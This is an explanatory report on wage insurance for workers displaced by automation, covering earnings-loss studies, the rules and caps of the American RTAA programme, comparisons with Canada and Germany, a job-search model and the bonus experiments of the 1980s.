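# Wage insurance for workers displaced by automation: what the evidence shows

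## Job loss, lower pay and the idea of wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay part of the difference between their old and new wages. Labour economists call workers displaced when they lose a job because a workplace closes, an employer lays off many people at once or a position disappears, and not because of their own conduct. The United States, Canada and Germany have each tried wage insurance on a small scale, mostly for workers aged 50 and over or workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Interest in the idea now extends beyond these groups. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, name artificial intelligence and decarbonisation as likely sources of further job loss, and argue that unemployment insurance and retraining have often fallen short.

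A worker who loses a $50,000-a-year job at age 50, when her plant closes, might search for six months and then accept a job at $40,000. She would lose $25,000 in wages while out of work and another $10,000 in each year of the new job. After two and a half years in that job, the pay cut would have cost her as much as the unemployment did. If the gap never closed and she retired at 65, the pay cut would total about $145,000.

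### How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

Economists estimate these losses by using payroll or social security records to track workers after a mass layoff and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. Later studies followed the approach Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used in 1993 with records from Pennsylvania, where the steel industry was in decline in the 1980s. They found that among workers who claimed unemployment insurance, earnings fell by about 66 percent at the time of the layoff and were still down about 24 percent six years later. Couch and Placzek did a similar study of Connecticut in 2010 and also found large, lasting losses.

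Most American records contain earnings but not hours, so researchers cannot use them to separate time out of work from lower hourly pay. Washington State is an exception because employers there must also report hours. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used its records to follow 2,690 people who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost the job around a mass layoff between 2008 and 2010. In the first quarter after the layoff, these workers earned $6,531 less than the comparison group, a loss equal to 49 percent of their earlier pay. Lost hours explained about three-quarters of the drop. Five years later, they worked only about 14 hours a quarter less than they otherwise would have, but still earned about 15 percent less. Lower hourly pay accounted for about 70 percent of that shortfall. Hourly pay had fallen by about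 12 percent at the layoff and hardly recovered afterwards. Over the five years, the average worker lost the equivalent of one year's earnings.

The Washington figures are probably low. Everyone in the comparison group had also been temporarily laid off at some point, and when the researchers widened the sample beyond benefit claimants, the loss after five years rose to 23 percent. They also kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year, which leaves out anyone who stopped working altogether.

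Displaced workers in Germany lose about as much in the long run as those in the United States, despite Germany's stronger safety net and lower wage inequality. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) paired each displaced man in their West German sample with a near-identical man who had not lost his job. The displaced men earned almost 30 percent less than their matches in the year of the layoff and 15 percent less ten years later.

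| Study | Workers | Earnings loss at the layoff | Earnings loss later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan | Pennsylvania benefit claimants, 1980s | 66% | 24% after six years |
| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut benefit claimants, around 2001 | 49% | 32% after six years |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State benefit claimants, 2008–2010 | 49% | about 15% after five years |
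| Schmieder and colleagues | West German men, 1980–1994 | almost 30% | 15% after ten years |

The German figure for the first period covers a full year, while the Washington figure covers one quarter, so the German drop looks milder than it was.

Losses also depend on the state of the economy at the time of the layoff. In Germany, they were more than twice as large in recessions as in booms. In the journal version of the study, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) add that losses grow with time out of work. If automation displaced many people within a short period, the recession estimates would be more relevant, because those workers would all be looking for jobs in the same weak market.

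Researchers disagree about why displaced workers' pay stays low. In Germany, most of the wage loss arose because displaced workers moved to firms that pay everyone less. In Washington, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) attribute only 17 percent of the loss to lower-paying employers. About 70 percent of the displaced workers they studied found an employer that paid at least as generously as the old one, but still took a wage cut. More than half of the loss came from the end of a good match, meaning a job in which the worker's particular skills were worth more to that employer than elsewhere. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury suggest that formal occupational training may make it easier for German workers to move between firms. The disagreement matters for wage insurance because a worker who has lost a good match cannot recover the old wage simply by holding out for a better-paying firm.

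### The latest American figures

The United States surveys displaced workers every two years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 7.4 million people lost jobs through displacement between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. By January 2026, about 66 percent of this longer-tenured group had found work, 18 percent were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 73 percent were back in work, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

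Finding work became no harder between the two surveys, but the new jobs more often paid less than the old ones. Among people who had lost a full-time job, found another and reported both wages, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. Counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* show that roughly 51 percent took a pay cut, and 27 percent took a cut of a fifth or more. Among people displaced from manufacturing, 56 percent earned less in the new job. The figure was 43 percent in professional and business services, which include many office jobs exposed to AI, although the numbers for single industries are small.

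These figures compare each person's pay before and after losing a job, without a comparison group, so they don't count the raises people would have received had they stayed. They also leave out the 197,000 people who moved from full-time to part-time work, so the true share of people worse off is higher than 51 percent for both reasons.

### Losses that come from technology

None of these figures covers automation alone. The American survey sorts displacement into closures and moves, insufficient work, and abolished positions. Workers whose tasks were taken over by software would most likely be counted under abolished positions, along with everyone who lost a job in an ordinary reorganisation. That category made up 44 percent of displacement among longer-tenured workers in 2023–2025.

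The closest evidence comes from *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), in which Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. As they explain in a plain-language summary, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they used almost all online job adverts to measure how far computer and software requirements had grown in each occupation, then compared the earnings losses of displaced workers by their old occupation. Workers from occupations with faster-growing requirements lost more. Braxton and Taska attribute this to new jobs in the old occupation requiring skills that displaced workers lack, which leads them to move to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills are still useful.

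In a preliminary draft, *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ivanov (2024) finds a similar result for Germany. Ivanov used worker surveys covering more than thirty years to measure how much the tasks of an occupation had changed since a person entered it. Among people who lost their jobs in plant closures, those whose occupations had changed more had larger losses.

Both studies cover people who lost jobs for any reason and then found that their occupation had changed. Neither measures what happens to people whose jobs machines took over, or covers AI systems that can do most of an occupation's work. The mechanism Braxton and Taska describe is still relevant to wage insurance, because it leaves people in lower-paid occupations, which is the situation the payment is meant for. Wage insurance would not help someone who finds no work. How well the evidence applies to AI therefore depends a good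 deal on whether displaced people can still find jobs, even poor ones.

### The gap in unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay during the job search. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks outside recessions, and it ends when the person starts a new full-time job. Some systems keep paying a reduced benefit to people in low-paid part-time work, but this is meant for temporary jobs and does not help someone in a permanent job at 80 percent of the old wage. Schmieder and colleagues calculate that German unemployment insurance replaces only about 25 percent of displaced workers' lost earnings, because it does not cover lower wages.

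Retraining is the usual answer to lower wages. If it succeeds, it closes the pay gap, which wage insurance never does. However, Hyman and colleagues cite a review of many programme evaluations in which the returns were weaker for older workers. Retraining also requires a household to live without a wage during the course and to guess correctly which sectors will be hiring when it ends, which is harder the faster technology changes.

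Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. Under the most recent American rules, the worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. The maximum total of $10,000 is about 7 percent of what the pay cut would cost her by the age of 65, which is little protection against a permanent loss. Supporters also argue that the payment shortens unemployment by making it worthwhile to take a lower-paid job sooner.

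### Why private insurers do not sell it

People buy private insurance for their houses and cars, and a fall in wages can cost a household more than losing either. Yet there is almost no private market for wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues give two likely reasons.

Workers cannot pledge their future earnings as security for a loan, because a lender cannot repossess a person's future labour the way it can repossess a house. This makes it hard for displaced workers to borrow against future wages and spread the loss over the rest of their careers. Private lenders face the same difficulty with student loans.

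Another obstacle to private wage insurance is adverse selection, meaning that the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Employees often know things about their own jobs that an insurer can't see, such as a lost contract or a manager's plans for the department. If an insurer charged everyone the same premium, people who expected to lose their jobs would sign up and people in safe jobs would stay away. The insurer would have to raise the premium to cover the claims, which would drive away more of the safer customers, until there might be no price at which the policy could sell. Economists have used this kind of private knowledge to explain why private insurers don't sell top-ups to unemployment insurance, and Hyman and colleagues extend the explanation to wage insurance by analogy. A government can avoid the problem by covering everyone and paying for the scheme out of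 taxes.

### Proposals and programmes since 1984

The earliest proposal Hyman and colleagues could find came from Robert Lawrence and co-authors at the Brookings Institution in 1984. Lawrence and Robert Litan made another in 1986, Lori Kletzer and Litan did so in 2001, and more followed in 2005, 2007 and 2015. Many resembled the scheme Congress eventually adopted, while some would have covered far more workers. Supporters expected the payment to compensate workers and also to draw them from shrinking industries into growing ones, where they could learn a new trade on the job while the government made up some of the difference in pay.

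Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme dating from 1962, offered training and extended unemployment benefits to workers displaced by trade. It was partly a political bargain, since compensating people harmed by imports helped to maintain support for lower trade barriers. In 2002 Congress added a wage insurance pilot to TAA, called Alternative Trade Adjustment Assistance (ATAA), for workers aged 50 and over, reasoning that retraining suited them less. Few people collected anything under the pilot. In 2009 a permanent version with looser rules, Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), replaced it. More than 30,000 people received RTAA payments between 2009 and 2021, an average of about $5,600 each. Hyman and colleagues found that eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the two years after job loss.

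Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for RTAA. Workers had to petition the Department of Labor and show that foreign competition had caused the layoffs, so those displaced by automation alone did not qualify. Investigators often had to use judgement to separate the effect of trade from that of new technology at the same firm. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed wage insurance for displaced workers in general, without the trade test, but Congress did not enact it.

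TAA began to close on July 1, 2022, under a sunset clause in a 2015 law. The Department of Labor estimated that the closure affected nearly 100,000 workers a year. Only 21,286 people took part in 2021, presumably because many eligible workers never claimed benefits. RTAA, as part of TAA, closed to newly displaced workers at the same time.

Congress has not renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that new groups of workers remained ineligible and that Congress was funding TAA only for people already in it. In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to renew the program, which her office says Congress "allowed to lapse in 2022" (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers*, 2026). All 29 of the bill's sponsors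 are Democrats. The last action LegiScan lists is the bill's referral to the House Committee on Ways and Means on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026).

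## How the payment is calculated, and what the caps do

The size of a wage insurance payment comes from a short formula:

yearly payment = subsidy rate × (old wage − new wage)

If a worker's pay falls by $8,000 a year and the subsidy rate is 50 percent, the worker receives $4,000 a year. RTAA, the American programme, paid at that rate for up to two years. Its benefit cap, the most one person could collect in total, was $10,000. Its earnings limit was $50,000 a year, and anyone whose new job paid more than that got nothing, however far their pay had fallen.

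A worker under the earnings limit received half the yearly gap for each year of payment, up to a total of $10,000. Over a full two years, payments reached that cap when the gap was $10,000 a year. Workers with smaller gaps got back half their loss, while those with larger gaps got back $10,000, which covered a smaller share of the loss as the gap grew.

### Which workers and which wages counted

Besides the age and trade tests, federal regulations (reproduced by CustomsMobile) required the new job to be full-time, or at least 20 hours a week alongside approved training. Each state set its own definition of full-time, which in Virginia was 32 hours, according to Virginia Works' *Quick overview for RTAA final rule* (2024). At first, workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job. From 2011, someone who started at 49 could begin collecting at 50 if the two-year period was still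 running.

The new job had to be with a different firm, and a company that had bought the old employer did not count as one. Some state officials wanted to relax this rule so that older workers could stay on at lower pay. The Department of Labor refused, explaining in the Federal Register's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2020) that a buyer could otherwise cut everyone's wages and leave the government to make up the difference.

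To measure the gap, state agencies multiplied the hourly rate in the last full week of the old job by the hours worked that week, and then by 52. They did the same for the first full week of the new job. For a machinist who went from $20 to $16 an hour, at 40 hours a week, the old wage would be $41,600 a year and the new one $33,280. Half the gap is $4,160 a year, or $80 a week.

The calculation left out bonuses, severance pay, employer pension contributions and employer-paid health insurance. A worker who moved to a job with the same hourly pay but no pension or health insurance therefore received nothing for the loss. Leaving out bonuses would matter more in office jobs where they make up a large part of pay.

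Under guidance issued in 2009, the payment formula ignored overtime and compared only hourly wages, according to Hyman and colleagues. They point out that this made it harder for workers to inflate their old wage just before a layoff. In 2020 the Department of Labor concluded that it had no legal basis for leaving overtime out. After that, overtime in the last week of the old job could raise the payment, while overtime in the new job could reduce it or push the worker over the earnings limit. The workers Hyman and colleagues studied lost their jobs before the change.

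The 2020 formula also covered a loss of hours. A worker who earned $25 an hour in both jobs but went from 40 hours a week to 32 would have had no wage gap under the 2009 guidance. Under the 2020 rule, her annual wage would have fallen from $52,000 to $41,600, and she could have collected $5,200 a year in a state that counted 32 hours as full-time.

States checked wages every month and recalculated the payment if the worker's pay had changed. The old wage stayed fixed at its level on the day of the layoff. If the worker who went from $40,000 to $32,000 got a 3 percent raise, her payment would fall from $4,000 to $3,520 a year, even if prices had also risen by 3 percent. The payment falls short of half the true loss partly because the formula leaves out the raises the worker would probably have had in the old job.

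The 2020 rule counted only jobs covered by state unemployment insurance, which generally excludes self-employment. Earlier guidance had let self-employed people collect payments, and the state estimated an hourly wage for them. A displaced translator or designer who turned to freelance work would probably get nothing under the 2020 rule.

### How a longer search shortened the payment

The two-year period began on the first day of the new job or when unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first. With the usual 26 weeks of unemployment insurance, someone who found work in week 20 could collect wage insurance for the full 104 weeks. Someone who found work after a year could collect for 78 weeks, because the period had started 26 weeks earlier, and someone who found work after two and a half years could not collect at all.

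| Weeks of search before the new job | Weeks of payment left | Total for a worker going from $40,000 to $32,000 | Total for a worker going from $50,000 to $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | 104 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 52 | 78 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 78 | 52 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 104 | 26 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 130 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

At first, the shorter period cost workers with small pay cuts the most. The worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 collected $10,000 a year, so she could reach the benefit cap in 52 weeks and lost nothing unless her search lasted more than a year and a half.

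Hyman and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of eligible workers who got a new job took longer than 26 weeks to do so. Many of them were out of work after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress had extended unemployment insurance, so their two years probably started later than the table assumes. The two years would also start later if automation displaced many people in a recession and Congress extended benefits again.

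A different rule applied to people who had first taken Trade Readjustment Allowances (TRA), the extended unemployment benefits that TAA paid to workers in training. Their two years began with the new job and were shortened by one week for each week of TRA. The benefit cap fell by the same proportion. Someone who had drawn TRA for 20 weeks could collect wage insurance for 84 weeks, up to about $8,080.

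Virginia Works gives a much lower maximum for the same case, $2,440, because its leaflet subtracts the dollar value of the 20 TRA payments of $378 from the benefit cap. The federal regulation does not include this subtraction, so a worker who relied on the leaflet would have expected less than a third of the amount the regulation allowed.

### What four workers would receive

The table below applies the $10,000 benefit cap and the $50,000 earnings limit to four pay cuts. It assumes that each worker found the new job before unemployment insurance ran out, stayed in it for two years and got no raise.

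| Old pay | New pay | Pay lost over two years | Total payment | Share of the loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| $90,000 | $48,000 | $84,000 | $10,000 | 12% |
| $110,000 | $55,000 | $110,000 | $0 | 0% |

The worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 received $4,000 a year and never reached the benefit cap. The one whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 reached it after one year and received nothing in the second. The one whose pay fell from $90,000 to $48,000 was entitled to $21,000 a year and reached the cap in the twenty-fifth week. The worker whose pay fell from $110,000 to $55,000 took the largest pay cut but received nothing, because her new pay was $5,000 over the earnings limit.

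The earnings limit also created a sharp drop in income at $50,000. Suppose the worker who used to earn $90,000 had two offers, one at $48,000 and one at $52,000. Over two years, the job at $48,000 would bring in $96,000 in wages and $10,000 in wage insurance, a total of $106,000 before tax. The job at $52,000 would bring in $104,000. The lower-paid job would leave her $2,000 better off over the first two years but $4,000 a year worse off after that. For a worker entitled to the full $10,000, any job paying between $50,000 and $55,000 would bring in less over two years than a job paying exactly $50,000.

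The $50,000 earnings limit applied separately to each year of the new job, so a worker who earned $52,000 in the first year and $48,000 in the second could collect in the second. States had to project a full year's earnings from the worker's current wage. People who commented on the 2020 rule worried that one good month could make a salesperson on commission appear to earn too much to qualify. If the projection was too high and the worker earned less than the limit, the state could pay the missed benefits afterwards.

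### Why few recipients reached the benefit cap

Hyman and colleagues report that 85 percent of recipients never reached the benefit cap. The average payment was about $5,600. Someone who collected for the full two years would receive that much if the pay gap were $5,600 a year, and someone who collected for less time would need a larger gap to receive the same amount.

The main reason is that these workers had not earned very much. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used state records on 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia, aged 45 to 54, who had received help from TAA or another federal job programme. Before the layoff they earned about $12,600 a quarter, or roughly $50,000 a year, in 2018 prices. Nearly 70 percent had no education beyond high school. The $10,000 cap reduced the payment to a person on $50,000 only if she lost more than a fifth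 of her pay and stayed at the lower wage for the whole two years. The $50,000 earnings limit could not affect her, since any job that paid less than her old one was also below the limit.

The 85 percent figure does not show how many people the earnings limit shut out, because they never became recipients. It also says little about displaced office workers who earned more. The higher the old wage, the bigger the pay cut a person needed before she could collect anything:

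| Old pay | Smallest pay cut that brings new pay down to $50,000 |
|---|---|
| $60,000 | 17% |
| $70,000 | 29% |
| $90,000 | 44% |
| $110,000 | 55% |

In the latest American survey, only about a quarter of displaced workers who found new full-time jobs took a pay cut of a fifth or more. After a cut of that size, someone who had earned $90,000 would earn $72,000 or less, which in many cases is still well above RTAA's earnings limit. If AI displaced analysts, programmers or managers on such salaries, most of those who took pay cuts would probably get nothing under RTAA's rules, and the rest would reach the benefit cap within months. Anyone designing a programme for this group should therefore not be reassured by the finding that the caps rarely mattered.

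One argument for keeping the earnings limit is that someone who still earns $72,000 needs help less than someone on $30,000. Hyman and colleagues note that some of RTAA's restrictions directed money towards displaced workers with poor job prospects. The new wage is a reasonable test if the programme is meant to prevent hardship, but if it is meant to insure people against losing a large part of their income, the test should be the size of the loss, whatever the new wage.

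### How inflation lowered the limits

In 2002, Congress set the benefit cap at $10,000 and the earnings limit at $50,000 for the ATAA pilot, according to the text of the law on GovInfo. The law did not link either figure to prices or wages.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose 74 percent, from an average of 179.9 in 2002 to 313.7 in 2024. To keep their 2002 value, the limits would have needed to reach about $17,400 and $87,200 by 2024. The $10,000 benefit cap was worth about $5,700 in 2002 dollars by then, a fall of 43 percent.

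Inflation also pushed workers over the earnings limit, because wages in the same job tend to rise with prices. A worker who went from $40,000 to $32,000 in 2002 could collect $8,000. If pay in both jobs had kept pace with prices, a worker making the same move in 2024 would have gone from about $69,700 to $55,800. She would have taken the same 20 percent cut and been no richer in real terms than the worker in 2002, but she would have been over the limit and received nothing.

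Congress raised the limits once, setting the benefit cap at $12,000 and the earnings limit at $55,000 between 2009 and 2011. By the same price index, matching the original values in 2009 would have taken about $11,900 and $59,600, so the increase fully restored the cap's value but only part of the limit's. Both then went back to their 2002 levels. When people commenting on the 2020 rule asked for higher figures, the Department of Labor replied that only Congress could change them. One commenter suggested replacing the $50,000 limit with the 75th percentile of national wages, which would have risen over time without new legislation.

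Raising both limits to their real 2002 value would have helped middle earners more than high earners. With a benefit cap of $17,400, the worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would get back 44 percent of her two-year loss instead of 25 percent. The worker whose pay fell from $90,000 to $48,000 would get back 21 percent instead of 12, and the one whose pay fell from $110,000 to $55,000 would get back 16 percent instead of nothing. Replacing half of the second worker's loss would require a benefit cap of $42,000.

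### How other programmes set the terms

The Canadian and German programmes had different subsidy rates and conditions, which Hyman and colleagues describe alongside RTAA's. The table also includes ATAA.

| Programme | Subsidy rate | Longest payment period | Who could qualify | Main condition on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA, United States | 50% | 2 years | Workers aged 50 and over displaced by trade | Payment period shortens once unemployment insurance runs out |
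| ATAA, United States | 50% | 2 years | Workers aged 50 and over displaced by trade | New full-time job within 26 weeks |
| Earnings Supplement Project, Canada | 75% | 2 years | A random sample of displaced workers in five cities | New full-time job within 26 weeks |
| Entgeltsicherung, Germany | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second | 2 years | Displaced workers aged 50 and over | Application before starting the new job |

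If each rate applied to an entire $8,000 annual pay gap, then over two years the Canadian programme would pay $12,000, RTAA $8,000 and the German programme $6,400. The German programme reduced the payment in steps, so the worker did not lose all of it at once.

The conditions on timing could matter more than the rates. Someone who found a job in the 27th week after the layoff would get nothing in Canada or under ATAA. Under RTAA, the same person would lose one week of payment out of 104 if her unemployment insurance had run out after 26 weeks. A strict 26-week deadline would have excluded more than 40 percent of the eligible American workers who found jobs, even with the same payment formula.

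On July 1, 2021, a year before the programme closed to new groups, American law returned to ATAA's stricter terms, including the 26-week deadline. In *TEGL 24 20*, a guidance letter, the Department of Labor said states should keep serving workers from groups certified before the closure, which is why Virginia was still publishing RTAA instructions in 2024.

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a separate trial for people leaving welfare, used a similar formula, but it paid half the gap between a person's new earnings and a fixed benchmark instead of their old wage. Two people who took the same new job would receive the same payment, even if one had earned twice as much before. Economists do not usually count this as wage insurance, because the payment does not depend on how much pay the person has lost.

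## How the payment changes a job search

Wage insurance can change a job search from the first week, before the worker collects anything. A worker who knows that the government will make up half of a pay cut can consider jobs she would otherwise refuse, and each application is worth more to her. Economists study these choices with a job search model that J. J. McCall published in 1970. Hyman and colleagues added wage insurance to the model to help explain their results from the American programme.

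### The choices a job seeker makes

The model follows one worker who has lost a job that paid a wage of w0. While she collects unemployment benefits, she decides how hard to search and the lowest wage she will accept, called her reservation wage. Searching harder raises her chance of getting an offer, but each further increase is harder to achieve, for instance because she has already applied for the most suitable openings. Each offer is a random draw from the range of wages open to her, and if she accepts one, she keeps the job for good.

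At the reservation wage, accepting and refusing leave her equally well off. Refusing costs her the wage, minus the benefits she goes on receiving, but gives her the chance of a better offer. A high offer is expensive to refuse and hard to beat, while a low one is cheap to refuse and easy to beat. The two sides balance at a single wage, R:

R − b + c = d × p × G

b is the benefit, c is the cost of searching for another period, and p is the chance that the search brings an offer. G is the average amount by which an offer exceeds R, counting offers below R as zero because she would refuse them. d converts a permanent raise into a single sum today. G also determines how hard she searches, because she adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain it brings, d × G.

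### What a 50 percent subsidy does to low offers

With wage insurance, the worker compares jobs by their pay including the payment. If s is the subsidy rate, a job that pays w is worth:

w + s(w0 − w), if w is below w0

w, if w is equal to w0 or higher

The table shows the result for a worker who used to earn $50,000, at a subsidy rate of 50 percent and without any caps.

| Wage offered | Payment per year | Total per year |
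|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The payment covers half the difference between $50,000 and any lower wage the worker is offered. She therefore loses more by refusing a low offer, since she gives up the payment as well as the wage. The payment also halves the gap between low offers, so holding out for $40,000 instead of $30,000 gains her $5,000 a year rather than $10,000. Both changes lower her reservation wage.

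Suppose this worker is 55, plans to retire at 65 and gets an offer of $40,000. She believes she could find a job at $45,000 if she waited, and would live on $20,000 a year in benefits until then. Without wage insurance, the better job is worth waiting up to 24 months for. If she could collect wage insurance until she retired, the first job would bring in $45,000 a year and the second $47,500, and she would gain from waiting only if she found the second job in less than 11 months.

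Hyman and colleagues assume permanent payments in the simplest version of their model, but RTAA paid for two years at most. If the worker collected only for the first two years of either job, it would be worth waiting up to about 22 months for the $45,000 job, because it would pay $5,000 a year more for the rest of her career. A temporary payment therefore lowers the reservation wage much less than a permanent one at the same 50 percent rate.

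### Why effort rises and unemployment shortens

Search effort rises because only people who find work can collect. Finding the $40,000 job would raise the worker's income by $20,000 a year without insurance and by $25,000 with it. Unemployment also becomes a little more attractive, since she may collect later, but a payment she might get later is worth less than one she could have now. In an appendix, Hyman and colleagues prove that effort rises as long as some of the offers she would accept are below her old wage. A worker who would refuse every pay cut never expects to collect, so she has no reason to search differently.

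Both responses shorten unemployment. The chance of starting a job in a given quarter is the chance of getting an offer multiplied by the chance of accepting it. A worker with a 30 percent chance of an offer and a 50 percent chance of accepting it has a 15 percent chance of starting work each quarter and needs 6.7 quarters on average. If insurance raised those chances to 33 and 55 percent, she would have an 18 percent chance of starting work each quarter and need about 5.5 quarters on average.

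### Why pay on return need not fall

The simple model implies lower pay in the new job, because the worker accepts some offers she would otherwise have refused. But it assumes that offers don't get worse during unemployment. They tend to worsen the longer a person is out of work, which economists call duration dependence. Skills can fade, and employers may treat a long gap as a bad sign.

For their main simulation, Hyman and colleagues assume that wage offers fall by 0.8 percent a month, or 2.4 percent a quarter, a rate that Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender estimated for Germany in 2016. Offers that averaged $40,000 at the layoff would average about $37,200 after three quarters and $36,300 after four. A worker who took a job after three quarters instead of four would be choosing from offers about $900 higher, which could make up for her willingness to accept lower pay.

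In the American data, too, people who took longer to find a job earned a smaller share of their old pay in the new one, even when Hyman and colleagues compared workers with similar education, tenure and former employers. Some of them might have earned less even if they had found work quickly, so the pattern does not prove that waiting lowered their pay. Hyman and colleagues therefore relied on the German figure.

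### What the simulation found

The full simulation is closer to the real programme. Offers worsen for 16 quarters, and both unemployment benefits and wage insurance end ten quarters after the layoff. Hyman and colleagues took most of the inputs from programme rules and earlier research. They chose the other three, which set the range of wage offers and the cost of searching, to match four figures from their data as closely as possible. These were the time ineligible workers spent out of work, their pay on return, and the effect of eligibility on each. Based on a survey, they assumed that 53 percent of eligible workers had heard of the programme and that the rest searched as if it did not exist.

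| Version | Quarters out of work without wage insurance | Effect of eligibility on quarters out of work | Effect on quarterly pay on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the data | 5.9 | −1.00 | +$338 |
| Offers fall 1.2% a quarter | 5.9 | −0.58 | −$32 |
| Offers fall 2.4% a quarter (main version) | 5.9 | −0.46 | −$41 |
| Offers fall 4.8% a quarter | 5.9 | −0.46 | −$61 |
| Main version, but offers do not fall | 11.8 | −0.28 | −$36 |
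| Main version, but with 26 weeks of unemployment benefits | 5.7 | −0.44 | −$42 |

In the simulation, pay on return to work falls by less than 1 percent, which supports the argument that an earlier return can offset lower standards. The simulated effect on time out of work is 0.46 to 0.58 quarters, about half the estimate from the data, but within its 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 quarters. This agreement is weak support for the model, because Hyman and colleagues tuned it to the same estimates and it still fell short on the main effect.

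The assumption about awareness may explain part of the shortfall. The main version implies a reduction of about 0.87 quarters among workers who knew about the programme. The estimate comes from firms where Hyman and colleagues expected many workers to collect the payment, so probably more than 53 percent of workers there knew about the programme.

Another possible reason is that the worker in the model never retires, so a temporary payment is small relative to her future earnings. By the formula in the appendix, ten quarters of payments on a $10,000 pay cut are worth about as much to her as a permanent raise of $570 a year. For a 50-year-old who plans to retire at 65, the same calculation gives about $1,100 a year.

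When job offers worsen the longer a worker is unemployed, the worker has less and less reason to search. Wage insurance offsets some of this, because the payment grows as wages fall. When Hyman and colleagues removed this worsening, known as duration dependence, from their model and left everything else unchanged, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work was about 40 percent smaller. They conclude that the programme is likely to work particularly well where offers worsen with time.

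The other versions give less support to this conclusion. When Hyman and colleagues halved the rate at which offers fell and chose the three free inputs again, the effect grew, and when they doubled the rate, it hardly changed. When they switched off duration dependence without adjusting anything else, ineligible workers stayed out of work for almost twelve quarters, twice as long as in the data, so that version does not describe realistic workers.

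The result for unemployment benefits is more useful for judging a programme for people displaced by automation. Under TAA, workers could receive benefits for far longer than the usual 26 weeks, which might have given wage insurance more unemployment to shorten. But limiting benefits to 26 weeks in the model reduced the effect of wage insurance by only 3.7 to 6.7 percent, depending on how fast offers fell.

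### How a flat bonus differs

A reemployment bonus is a fixed sum paid to someone who finds a job before a deadline and keeps it for some months. Like wage insurance, it makes work more attractive relative to unemployment. But the bonus does not grow as the new wage falls, as wage insurance does, so the gap between a $30,000 offer and a $40,000 offer stays the same.

RTAA's benefit cap made it work more like a flat bonus paid in instalments. A worker who used to earn $50,000 would get the same $10,000 over two years at any new wage below $40,000.

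Davidson and Woodbury (2000) show in *Wage-Rate Subsidies for Dislocated Workers* that a bonus and a wage subsidy can be designed to give identical results. In an earlier version of the paper, they used findings from bonus experiments to simulate a payment of half the wage gap. Those experiments are useful indirect evidence on wage insurance because states assigned the bonus offers at random.

### The bonus experiments of the 1980s

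*Personal Reemployment Accounts* (Levine and Lordeman, 2006) reviews trials in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington. Each state's trial offered a bonus to some unemployment insurance claimants but not others. To collect it, claimants had to find a full-time job by a deadline and keep it for about four months.

| State | Average bonus | Deadline for finding a job | Typical cut in time on benefits | Cut under the best design |
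|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $500 | 11 weeks | 1.15 weeks | only one design |
| Pennsylvania | $500 or $1,000 | 6 or 12 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| Washington | $300, $600 or $900 | about 6 or 11 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 0.75 weeks |

Larger bonuses worked better, as the model implies. In Washington only the largest bonus had a clear effect, and in both Pennsylvania and Washington the best design combined the largest bonus with the longer deadline. Pennsylvania also tried a bonus that shrank each week, but it had no significant effect. Many claimants in Pennsylvania left the benefit rolls just before their deadline, so they had probably searched harder as it approached. In all three states, people who took jobs sooner did not accept lower pay.

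The Illinois result probably overstates what a bonus can do. During the trial, a federal programme that extended benefits to 38 weeks ended. The bonus cut time on benefits by 1.78 weeks for claimants who qualified for the extension, but by 0.71 weeks for those limited to the usual 26 weeks, which is similar to the effect in the other two states. Hyman and colleagues' simulation showed much less sensitivity to the length of benefits, so their reassurance on this point needs some caution.

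Illinois's unemployment insurance system saved more in benefits than it spent on bonuses. The systems in Pennsylvania and Washington lost money, even though up to a third of the people who earned a bonus in Washington never collected it. A later analysis of the Pennsylvania and Washington trials found that the most cost-effective design would have been a small bonus with a long deadline, offered only to the half of claimants most likely to use up their benefits.

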